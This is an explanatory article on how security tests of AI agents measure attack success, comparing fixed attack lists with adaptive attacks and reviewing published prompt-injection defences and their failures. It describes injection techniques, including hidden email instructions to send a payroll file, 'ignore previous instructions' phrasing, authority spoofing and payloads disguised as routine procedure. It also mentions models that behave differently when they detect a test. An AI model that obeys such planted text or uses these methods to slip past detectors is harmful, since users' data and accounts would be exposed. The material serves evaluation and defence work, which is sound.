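# How security tests of AI systems go wrong, and how repeated testing exposes the errors

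## What a security test of an AI system measures

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games to cybersecurity and then to AI. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people without a background in those fields knew the term. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Developers, auditors and buyers now use such tests to judge how secure a system is, and they often receive the result as a single percentage. That percentage is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because of how the tests work.

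A security test attacks a target system, which consists of a language model together with its instructions, the tools it can use, the data it can reach, its permissions and its safeguards. A tester can learn little about the danger from the model alone. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on their work at Microsoft, gives the example of one model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another, where the possible harm is much greater.

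Attacks on such systems come in two main kinds. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer forbids, so the attacker is the person at the keyboard. In a prompt injection the attacker is usually someone else, who plants instructions in content that the system will read (an email, a web page, a file) so that it serves the attacker instead of its user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term more widely and calls the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection. The trick works because current AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages by themselves, generally join the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data into one input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* compares this to an old problem in computer security. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.)

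### One attack from start to finish

In an invented example, a company has an AI assistant that reads email, opens files and sends messages for its staff. Before putting the assistant to work, the company has a tester try 1,000 emails on it, each with hidden instructions. The emails come from a fixed payload list, a set of attacks collected before the test and replayed unchanged. The tester sends each email once, and the test software reports 330 successes, or 33 percent.

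To create one of the thousand emails, somebody first chose a goal, in this case to get the payroll file to an outside address. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm an attacker could do and working backwards to the ways of doing it, because a test that starts from attack techniques is less likely to find anything that matters in the real world. Somebody then wrote the payload, the text or file that carries the attack. This one looks like a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice, but a line near the bottom tells the assistant to reply with the latest payroll file attached. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which a scammer's email tells an email-summarising assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show the user a malicious link.

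The test harness is the software that presents attacks to the target, runs the target, records what happens and scores the outcome. It puts the email into a mock inbox and gives the assistant an ordinary task, such as summarising the morning's mail. AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that CAISI used for its experiments, works similarly. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious "injection task", and the agent uses simulated tools in one of four simulated settings, including an office workspace and a bank.

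When the assistant runs, it may never open the email, read the line and ignore it, open the payroll file and stop there, or send the file off. The harness records every step. The assistant might act differently in a real inbox. This concern is growing because models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

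A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether the attack succeeded. *Divide and Inject* (2026), a paper on injections that reach an agent in fragments, uses a model as the judge and prints its instructions. The judge receives the attacker's objective, the user's original request and the record of what the agent did, and must answer "Success" or "Failure". The attack succeeds only if the agent acted on the malicious text; reading it is not enough. Other tests use different criteria. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also met set criteria for concealment. Suppose the assistant sends the payroll file and then mentions this openly in its summary of the morning's mail. The attack succeeds under the *Divide and Inject*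 instructions, but it would probably fail under the competition's rules because the assistant disclosed what it had done.

The harness combines the verdicts into an attack success rate. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, writes the calculation out:

ASR = (100 / N) × (success₁ + success₂ + … + success_N)

Here N is the number of recorded runs, and each success term is 1 or 0. In *LivePI*, 50 attacks arrived by email, and between one and ten of them (2 to 20 percent) succeeded, depending on the model. A second benchmark, *LongPIBench* (2026), also measures how often a model meets the attacker's goal when there is no attack. Without this check, a tester would count things the system does anyway as successful attacks. On email summaries, the rate without an attack was 2 percent for two small models and zero for three others.

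Finally, severity is how much harm the weakness could do in the system as deployed. The success rate doesn't measure it, since most benchmarks record only whether an attack succeeded. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) notes this about the three benchmarks it reviews. CAISI's experiments included a group of five injection tasks with an average success rate of 57 percent. That average counts a success the same whether the task was to send a harmless email to a stranger or to email out the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, delete the originals and demand a ransom for them.

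### Proof of a weakness and measurement of security

The easiest thing to establish from 330 successes out of 1,000 is that the assistant has a weakness. The company can open one of the 330 records and see that the payroll file was sent to an outside address. One such record proves the weakness exists, however the tester picked that email and however many others failed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates, because it produces examples without trying to quantify anything. Red-teaming can also find things that nobody thought to count. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that this makes it different from benchmarking, which measures kinds of harm that someone has already defined.

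Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, since a system with no known weakness may have one that nobody has found yet. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument that does not make the password secure. If the harness had recorded 0 successes out of 1,000, the company would have learned only that those 1,000 emails failed on that occasion.

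The company is more likely to quote the 33 percent, though, which is a different kind of claim. The figure is supposed to measure how secure the assistant is, and readers may use it to compare the assistant with next year's version or a competitor's product. Supporting it takes far more evidence than one working attack.

The hijacking competition produced both kinds of claim from the same data. Its 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts worked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack worked against every model, which thirteen successful attacks, one per model, are enough to prove. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. Concluding that the weakest model is 17 times as easy to hijack as the strongest requires assuming much more, for instance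 that participants attacked both with equal effort and skill.

These rates are also hard to compare with those of another test. For indirect prompt injection, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports rates from 9.5 to 66.2 percent across the agents it covers, so its lowest figure is above the competition's highest. This doesn't show that DTap tested weaker agents, because the two tests use "attack success rate" for different measurements. The competition's overall rate, about 3 percent, is a share of attempts by people who were still looking for an attack that worked, and who also had to conceal it. DTap's figures summarise results across a catalogue of attack categories, from swapping the recipient of an email to planting damaging admissions in legal filings.

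### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem by comparison with a hypothetical medical trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one. Three years later, 40 percent of patients on the standard treatment are alive, compared with 65 percent on the new one. These numbers are indisputable for the patients in the trial, but the researchers want to know what the treatments would do for a much larger population, most of whom never took part. The survival rate that population would have on the new treatment is the estimand, the quantity the researchers want to know, and 65 percent is an estimate of it. Calling the new treatment "superior" further assumes that three-year survival is the right measure and leaves out side effects and cost.

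The same steps lie between a red-teaming result and a statement about security. If one jailbreaking method scores 65 percent on some system and another scores 40, those are facts about particular prompts on a particular day. The estimand behind them is what Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, and it has no definite value until someone specifies a threat model. In their version a threat model has three parts: success criteria *s*, a distribution of goals *D*, and the conditions *C* under which the attacker works. In the simplest case, with one unaltered request and one response, the quantity is

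α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D.

A security test measures how often the target system's response, L(P), meets the criteria for success when a goal P is drawn from the goals that matter. The paper develops this definition for jailbreaks, where the goal is a forbidden request, and argues that the ideas also apply to other forms of red-teaming. For the email assistant, L(P) is whatever it does after reading an email that pursues goal P.

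The success criteria represent the correct verdict, which is the one an expert would give after applying the policy properly. The judge in the harness only approximates that expert. A criterion can be precise and still be bad. For example, a test could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly. A more likely mistake is to treat refusal as security. An email assistant that ignored all incoming mail would score a perfect 0 out of 1,000 but be useless. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, warns that a model that refuses every sensitive request scores well on a test that only counts refusals, and recommends adding harmless requests to catch this.

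Someone has to decide which goals matter and in what proportions. The same assistant can have very different rates on a list made up mostly of requests for a harmless reply and on one made up mostly of requests for payroll data. The proportions could reflect what real attackers want, if that is known, or what the company fears most. The fictional list contains a mixture of goals, but nothing suggests that its compiler meant the mixture to represent anything.

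The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can see, how many tries he gets, which techniques he uses, and whether he may revise an attack after watching it fail. Participants in the competition could see the full conversation, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* calls a permissive threat model. Technique alone can change the result a lot. On email summaries with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, *LongPIBench* found that five simple kinds of injection succeeded between 0 and 3 percent of the time, while a sixth, "authority spoofing", succeeded 69 percent of the time. If a little under half the emails in a payload list used authority spoofing and the rest were spread evenly over the other five kinds, the overall success rate against that model would be 33 percent, compared with less than 2 percent if the list had no authority spoofing.

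### When two rates can be compared

Suppose a competitor advertises an assistant with a success rate of 20 percent, and we want to know whether it is more secure than the one that scored 33 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make such a comparison meaningful.

They call one of them conceptual coherence, which means the two estimands must be comparable. No medical journal would accept a comparison of three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. The authors found equivalent comparisons in published work on jailbreaks, such as a rate from single tries set against a rate that counts a goal as met if any of several hundred tries works. The metric's name makes this mistake easy because it suggests a share of attacks. In jailbreak studies it is normally a share of attack *goals*, and the criteria for meeting a goal vary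 by study.

The other condition is measurement validity, which requires each rate to accurately measure what it is meant to estimate. The judge's verdicts have to match the success criteria, and the goals in the test have to represent those in the threat model. If the judge mistakes one assistant's refusals for compliance more often than the other's, two equally secure assistants will appear to differ in security.

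Running the identical test on two products doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. The authors describe a developer whose team has trained a new version of a system on the test material without the evaluator's knowledge. The test procedure is unchanged, but the comparison with the old version is worthless. The procedures also don't always have to be identical. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, but it can still measure the same thing in both.

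An earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), made the stronger claim that success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The 2026 version is more useful to a buyer because it says what a seller would have to demonstrate. Doing so is still difficult. The authors found that studies often define their rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code, so an outsider frequently can't tell whether two numbers are comparable.

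### Validity and reliability

A test is reliable to the degree that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the degree that it measures what people say it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly worried about validity, although statistics courses spend much of their time on reliability, with confidence intervals and significance tests.

Chu and colleagues assembled 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten in each of 16 categories. They reported that jailbreaks in the category "Political Activities" succeeded over 80 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying would clearly have violated the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and clearly would not have violated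 it for two. Several requests only asked whether the model was able to do something, such as write talking points for a speech. Repeating the test would probably give about 80 percent again, and a thousand more requests of the same sort would make that figure very precise, but it still wouldn't be the rate at which those models break OpenAI's policy.

The email test can go wrong in the same way. If the 1,000 emails were a random sample of the attacks that matter, and the judge made no mistakes, the standard formula would put the true success rate between about 30 and 36 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That margin accounts only for chance differences between random samples. But these emails were not a random sample. Someone collected them before the test began, without knowing anything about this assistant or its defences.

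## Why fixed lists of attacks miss weaknesses

The 1,000 emails in the invented test are a sample of what attackers had already tried, mostly on other systems. Whoever compiled the list may have taken them from research papers, public benchmarks and old competitions. If 330 of them work on the company's assistant, the company has a problem wherever the emails came from. But if the company then installs a filter, replays the list and gets 0 successes, the filter may stop those 1,000 emails and little else. So when a fixed list gives a misleading result, it usually makes the system look more secure than it is.

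*PISmith* (2026) gives an extreme example of a weakness that fixed attacks miss. Its attack tool, also called PISmith, is a language model that learns to write prompt injections by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for each success). On GPT-5-nano, a small model that OpenAI had equipped to resist injections, PISmith reached a success rate of 95 percent, while the fixed attacks in the comparison never succeeded. Some of the gap may come from extra tries, since each fixed attack had one try per task and the paper also scores PISmith over ten. Even so, a tester using only the fixed attacks would have given a perfect score to a model that PISmith could hijack on nearly every task.

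### Defences that fit the published attacks

The people who build defences read the same papers as the people who compile lists of attacks. They use published attacks as examples when they train a model to ignore injections or a filter to recognise them, and they often test the result on attacks of the same kind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the public datasets are so limited that a defence can easily overfit to them. A system that has overfitted to familiar cases is still partly useful in many other applications of machine learning, but in security the attacker chooses the cases and has every reason to choose unfamiliar ones.

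MetaSecAlign is a version of the open model Llama-3.3 70B that was trained further to resist ready-made injections. Nasr and colleagues attacked both models in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, first with one ready-made template and then with an automated search that could revise its attack up to 800 times per scenario. The extra training cut the template's success rate from 35 to 5 percent, but the search's only from 100 to 96 percent. It did slow the search, raising the median number of attempts before the first success from 14 to 37. Testing with the template alone would have suggested that the training prevented six in seven successful attacks.

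Researchers working on image classifiers had met this problem years earlier. An attacker can slightly alter a picture's pixels so that a classifier misreads it, and an obvious defence is to train the classifier on altered pictures. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of alterations soon failed against attackers who computed new ones. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the phrase "a false sense of security" in the title of a paper on circumventing such defences, and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) wrote another on adaptive attacks against them. According to Nasr and colleagues (2025), who include Carlini and Tramèr, training gave meaningful robustness only when it computed new attacks as it went along, and then only against the types of attack it included. They consider language models the harder case. Image researchers had strong automatic attacks and clear definitions of success, which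 language-model testers so far lack.

### How an adaptive attack works

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the target's defences and replies. Nasr and colleagues describe all of their adaptive attacks as versions of a single loop. The attacker proposes one or more payloads, scores them by trying them on the target, and uses the most promising ones to update the method for producing the next batch.

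Suppose an attacker wants a company's AI assistant to send him the payroll file. His first email asks for it outright, and the assistant ignores him. His second presents the request as part of the month-end accounts procedure, and the assistant opens the file but doesn't send it. He keeps the second email and works on getting the assistant to send the file. A test with a fixed list would record both emails as failures and move on to an unrelated one, even though the second had nearly worked.

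The study used four families of attack, all built on this loop:

- Gradient-based attacks calculate, from the model's internal numbers, which words to swap in order to make the forbidden output more likely. They normally need access to those internals, and the team used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train an attacker model. It sent a payload, saw the response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. The team ran 32 such sessions for each item and used the results to improve the attacker.
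- Search attacks leave the attacker model as it is and build up a pool of attempts. One language model rewrites earlier payloads, a second rates the outcome from 1 to 10, and a program keeps the best ones while making sure that they differ from each other.
- Human attackers do all of this in their heads.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning papers use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows how the defence works, whereas security specialists use it for one who refines an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. Nasr and colleagues' work on a defence called MELON shows the two separately. MELON runs an agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the outside text, so MELON flags the action. A search without knowledge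 of MELON still succeeded 76 percent of the time on Llama-3.3 70B, because it found by chance payloads that took effect only in the first run. When the team gave the search full details of MELON, it soon produced payloads designed to behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside data so that the model can tell it from instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data, and RPO adds wording optimised against jailbreaks. Three others (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) change the model through training. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors, separate models that look for attacks and block them. MELON and Data Sentinel rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such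 as a hidden test phrase.

Most of these defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The table below covers the defences that the team tested on AgentDojo, each with three different models. In each cell, the number before the arrow is the percentage of scenarios in which the ready-made template worked, and the number after it is the percentage in which the search found at least one successful attack.

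| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 6 → 94 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 0 → 64 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 4 → 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 4 → 82 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 0 → 84 |

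Tests of Spotlighting show how easily a fixed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. When Spotlighting was used with MetaSecAlign, the template succeeded 1 percent of the time, but it succeeded only 5 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign with no added defence. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, it succeeded 28 percent of the time with Spotlighting and 30 percent without it. The search succeeded 99 percent of the time against Spotlighting with either model.

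The template never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a tester who relied on it couldn't have told whether any of the seven defences had an effect. The search found attacks against the same model in 47 to 81 percent of the scenarios.

These rates can't be used to rank the defences. GPT-5 Mini appears to do worse behind the Protect AI detector (81 percent) than with no defence (75 percent), but the team left out some attack goals for that detector because it blocked data the attack needed, and the search results vary a lot between runs. The team tested the remaining defences separately, with other benchmarks and attacks. Circuit Breakers failed every time on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With Data Sentinel in place, the team redirected a model from one text-sorting task to another, and it did the wrong task with over 80 percent accuracy, about what they would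 have got with no defence.

A search rate can also be low because the defense keeps the model from doing its ordinary work. PIGuard held up best on all but one of the models in the table, yet Gemini-2.5 Pro completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74 percent without it.

The study also left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside data, so an injection usually can't add one. The team skipped these designs because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and noted that the designs suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. The results show weaknesses in twelve defences, but not that every possible design would fail.

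In the human part of the study, over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. The organisers gave them a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo, and they had to write text that would hijack the agent. The organisers ran every scenario once with a defence and once without, to compare the results, and didn't tell participants that there might be a defence. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, so people had a reason to keep revising after an attack worked.

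For every challenge, at least one participant succeeded. In the 29 scenarios that both the crowd and the automated search attempted, the crowd succeeded in all and the search in 69 percent, although this compares many people with a single run of the program. The share of individual submissions that worked is harder to interpret, because it depends on who took part as well as on the defence. Participants varied greatly in skill and effort, and some may have submitted the same thing repeatedly. Against Gemini-2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8 percent with PromptGuard, but this is unlikely to mean that PromptGuard helps attackers.

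### What a single pass leaves out

Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how many successful attacks a tester misses by stopping at the target's first reply in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. Language models attacked other language models in 21 scenarios, for up to 15 rounds each. The attacking model could see all the earlier replies and change its approach, while the defending model had no memory of earlier rounds. Between 0 and 1 percent of attacks succeeded in the first round, compared with between 8.3 and 19.0 percent over 15 rounds with the same scenarios, attackers, defenders and scoring rules.

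However, an attacker with fifteen rounds also has more chances to succeed by luck. If each try had an independent 1 percent chance of working, at least one of fifteen would work about 14 percent of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from the replies. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a single pass misses most of what a persistent attacker finds, but weaker evidence about how much of the gain comes from reading the replies. Measuring that would require a comparison with fifteen unrelated attacks.

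Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. That model missed so many even though it could revise its attacks, so a fixed list from one source probably misses more.

Averages also hid some weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had overall attack success rates of 8.3 and 11.1 percent, which Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. But in one scenario, attackers beat Opus 60 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7 percent. Each scenario had few runs, so both figures are rough (the 95 percent confidence intervals are 36 to 80 and 1 to 30), but they are clearly different. A list without that scenario would have missed this weakness in Opus.

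### The target's own tools and data

Someone who compiles attacks on other systems can't know where the target company keeps its payroll file, or that its accountants message the staff every month. An attacker who can look at the target will use such details. In one AgentDojo scenario, the user asks for the participants in a calendar event. Several payloads from Nasr and colleagues' search were written as part of the event's own record, and presented emailing the attacker as a routine step in getting the list. Text like this is hard to detect because it contains no open instruction to disobey anyone. It reads like office procedure, and a detector strict enough to stop it would also block a lot of genuine office procedure.

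Results from He and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the fit between an attack and its target matters. They tried several fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model with no defence, using 420 combinations of user task and attacker task. An attack that simply told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions worked 25 percent of the time. One that imitated the definitions of the agent's tools worked 42 percent of the time, and one that imitated the hidden markers between chat messages worked 46 percent of the time. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same three attacks worked 8, 13 and 30 percent of the time. The more successful attacks looked more like the text these models were built to read.

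The automated search also seems to have produced little that was new. Nasr and colleagues looked over its attacks and noticed encodings, foreign languages, fake system logs and other disguises, but no completely new strategy. The search succeeded by fitting familiar techniques to a particular task, model and defence, so a test using a fixed list could have included every one of those techniques and still measured a low success rate. Adding techniques to a list therefore helps only up to a point.

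### Variety of wording and variety of technique

A list can also contain far fewer techniques than its length suggests. He and colleagues describe one technique that tells the agent the user's task is already finished and then gives it a new one. Another disguises the attacker's request as an item in the agent's own to-do list. Someone could write a thousand emails that all claim the task is finished, each with a different sender, account number and file name, and a system that had learned to ignore false claims of completion might resist them all.

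Programs usually measure variety by comparing texts, for instance by counting shared phrases. Names and numbers then dominate the comparison, so two emails that use the same trick can look quite different. The method can also understate variety, because one email may combine several techniques and still count as a single entry.

Developers often harden an agent by attacking it automatically, collecting every attack that works, and training the agent to resist those attacks. He and colleagues tested whether a bigger collection produces a better defence, as one would expect. They ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33 percent and collected 4,282.

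They then trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had met in training, one fixed and two adaptive. The researchers compared the copies by the worst of their three results. At worst, the copy trained on 7,132 attacks was hijacked on 47.5 percent of tasks, and the copy trained on 4,282 was hijacked on 27.5 percent. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* gives these results as 19 and 11 tasks out of 40.

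According to the researchers, an attack tool that finds a working trick keeps using it because the trick keeps earning the reward. Both tools include a check meant to prevent this, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool got around the check by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text.

To test the explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, then broke the descriptions down mathematically into a small "dictionary" of basic techniques. A language model then rated how well the dictionary accounted for a separate, unseen set of attacks, giving an explainability score (ES) between 0 and 1. If a tool keeps finding new techniques, the score should rise as its collection of attacks grows. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or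 drifted down from early on.

They also built an attack tool of their own, with an extra reward for unfamiliar techniques:

extra reward = success × (1 − ES)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and ES measures how well the techniques already in the dictionary explain the new attack. A working attack that only rewords a known technique has an ES near 1 and gets almost no extra reward. A failed attack gets none, so the tool can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. The tool's score on the unseen attacks reached about 0.60. It also collected 8,299 working attacks, more than either of the others, and the copy of the model trained on these did best, with a worst result of 20 percent. Evidently, a large collection does no harm if it is varied enough.

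The gap between 19 and 11 tasks is large, but the test covered only 40 tasks. If we treat the two results as independent samples of 40, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 41 percentage points. He and colleagues repeated the comparison of PISmith with RL-Hammer in three other settings, using a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in two settings, by one task and by two tasks, and the stronger defence in the third, by one task. The collections also differed in ways other than technique, and as Help Net Security notes, nobody has checked the model that rates technique coverage against human judgement. The article also notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

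The safest conclusion is that 7,132 attacks did not protect the model better than 4,282. A vendor who advertises thousands of tested attacks therefore hasn't shown how much the tests cover, and a buyer should ask how many techniques the attacks represent. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that the attacks in their benchmark had a text similarity of only 0.02 to 0.14 to those in existing benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. This shows that the wording was new, but the techniques may not have been.

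### What fixed lists are good for

The most obvious advantage of fixed lists is their low cost. One pass through 80 AgentDojo scenarios takes 80 runs. A search with a limit of 800 attempts per scenario could take up to 64,000, plus the cost of the models that write and rate the attacks. A company can afford to replay a list after every software update, but it probably can't afford to repeat a search that often.

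A list can also be repeated exactly, unlike a search. If an email failed last month and works today, the tester can compare the two records to look for what changed. A search produces different attacks each time, and its results vary a lot between runs, so a rise in its success rate may be luck. Jain and colleagues released recorded attacks for replay along with their live attackers, so others can run both kinds of test.

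Old attacks still work on many systems. On average, the five fixed attacks in the comparison by He and colleagues hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B model 33 percent of the time. A good fixed attack can even outperform a poor adaptive one. On the undefended Llama model, the attack that imitated chat markers succeeded on 30 percent of 420 task combinations, while two adaptive searches with up to about 250 attempts each succeeded on 7.5 and 17.5 percent of 40 tasks. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different. The searches also used a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to write the attacks. An adaptive test with a weak attacker can make a system look safer than it is, just as a fixed list can.

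A fixed list is most useful for catching the return of a known fault. Suppose the company discovers that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in fake invoices, fixes this and adds the invoices to its list. Six months later, somebody rewrites the assistant's instructions and accidentally undoes the fix. The next replay will probably reveal this within minutes, and the tester will know exactly which emails got through. The list doesn't need to represent real attackers for this purpose, because the company is only checking whether one particular repair still holds.

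This case is weaker than it first appears, because the fault might come back in a form that responds only to a different wording. The old invoices would then all fail while a new one would work. Keeping several versions of each attack reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. A list also stops measuring improvement once its score reaches zero, though it can still reveal some old faults if they return. The template in Nasr and colleagues' study scored 0 percent on GPT-5 Mini with every defence and with none, so a developer could have removed a defence and seen no change in the result.

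### Attackers with less time and information

Defenders of fixed lists can also object that adaptive tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a lot of computing power. Their search received the detectors' confidence scores, and their human participants could read the agent's reasoning. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant normally sees none of this, and staff may well notice after a few dozen odd emails. On this view, a defence that fails against an attacker with 800 tries and a full view of the target may still stop nearly every attacker the company will face. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they recommend detectors as a limited but useful way to block unsophisticated attacks.

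The objection to the headline rates is fair, but the number of attempts weakens it considerably. Where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts was between 13 and 46 against Gemini-2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. One patient person could make that many attempts by hand, and wouldn't have to make them on the victim's assistant. If the company uses a commercial product, an attacker may be able to buy the same product, set up a mock inbox, rehearse there and send only the finished email. An assistant that the company built itself, with private tools and data, is much harder to rehearse against, so the objection is stronger there.

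Which test is realistic therefore depends on the threat model. Replaying a fixed list once simulates an attacker who sends old attacks and never checks the results. Such attackers exist, and a score of 0 out of 1,000 is some reassurance about them. Against a more persistent attacker, the result depends heavily on how many tries they get.

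## How the number of attempts changes the result

Suppose the 1,000 emails in the invented test pursue 50 different goals, with 20 emails for each. The 330 successes might all belong to 17 goals that nearly every email achieved, or they might be spread over all 50. From this one test, the company could report three different figures under the name "attack success rate":

- The rate per attempt is 330 out of 1,000, or 33 percent.
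- The rate per goal on one try is the share of goals that an attacker would achieve with a single email. If he picks one of the 20 at random, this is also 33 percent on average, but only because every goal has the same number of emails.
- The rate per goal within 20 tries is the share of goals for which at least one email worked. It could be anywhere from 34 percent (17 goals) to 100 percent.

The gap between the last figure and the other two usually grows with the number of tries. If an attack has probability *p* of working each time, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, all of *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Therefore

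Pr(at least one success in *k* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 10 percent chance of working at least once in 10 tries, 63 percent in 100 and 98 percent in 392.

### The best of 392 responses

The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critique. Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, GCG, on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG. Llama 2 is a Meta model from 2023, so these figures don't measure how secure current models are, but this way of counting is still common.

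GCG adds a string of odd-looking text to a forbidden request and improves the string over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues then took one response per request and checked whether the model had complied. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects each word. It collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model selected the most promising response, and the judge checked that one.

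GCG's 0.31 is a success rate on one try, while Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is in effect a success rate within 392 tries. A request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 would probably count as a failure for GCG and almost certainly as a success for Generation Exploitation. Generation Exploitation might still be the better method, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG would also get 392 tries, using strings from its 500 steps.

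They also repeated the experiment with 100 requests, taking 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings, but the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. With more randomness, the chance of success fell for many requests, but more requests went from almost no chance to a small one. A small chance of success barely raises the average for a single response, but it makes at least one success in 49 much more likely. In an extreme case, if 20 of 100 requests always work and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20 percent with either one try or 49. If all 100 requests work a fifth of the time, the rate is still 20 percent with one try but almost 100 percent with 49.

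### Repeating the plain request

If 392 tries can make almost any method look good, a tester needs to know how often an attacker would succeed with the same number of tries and no method. Chouldechova and colleagues measured this using 160 requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. That study compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing each about 50 tries per request, and sent each plain request once as a baseline. The baseline succeeded 31 percent of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in Chu and colleagues' study.

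Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to that model 50 times each, with the randomness setting (the "temperature") at 2.0, which is very high. At least one response counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88 percent, give or take 4, and most of the others below 60. The judges in the two studies weren't identical, so we can't conclude that the best jailbreak is hardly better than asking 50 times. But comparing a jailbreak with a single plain request counts the benefit of extra tries as part of the jailbreak's effect. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-*k* rate also report the rate for *k* plain requests.

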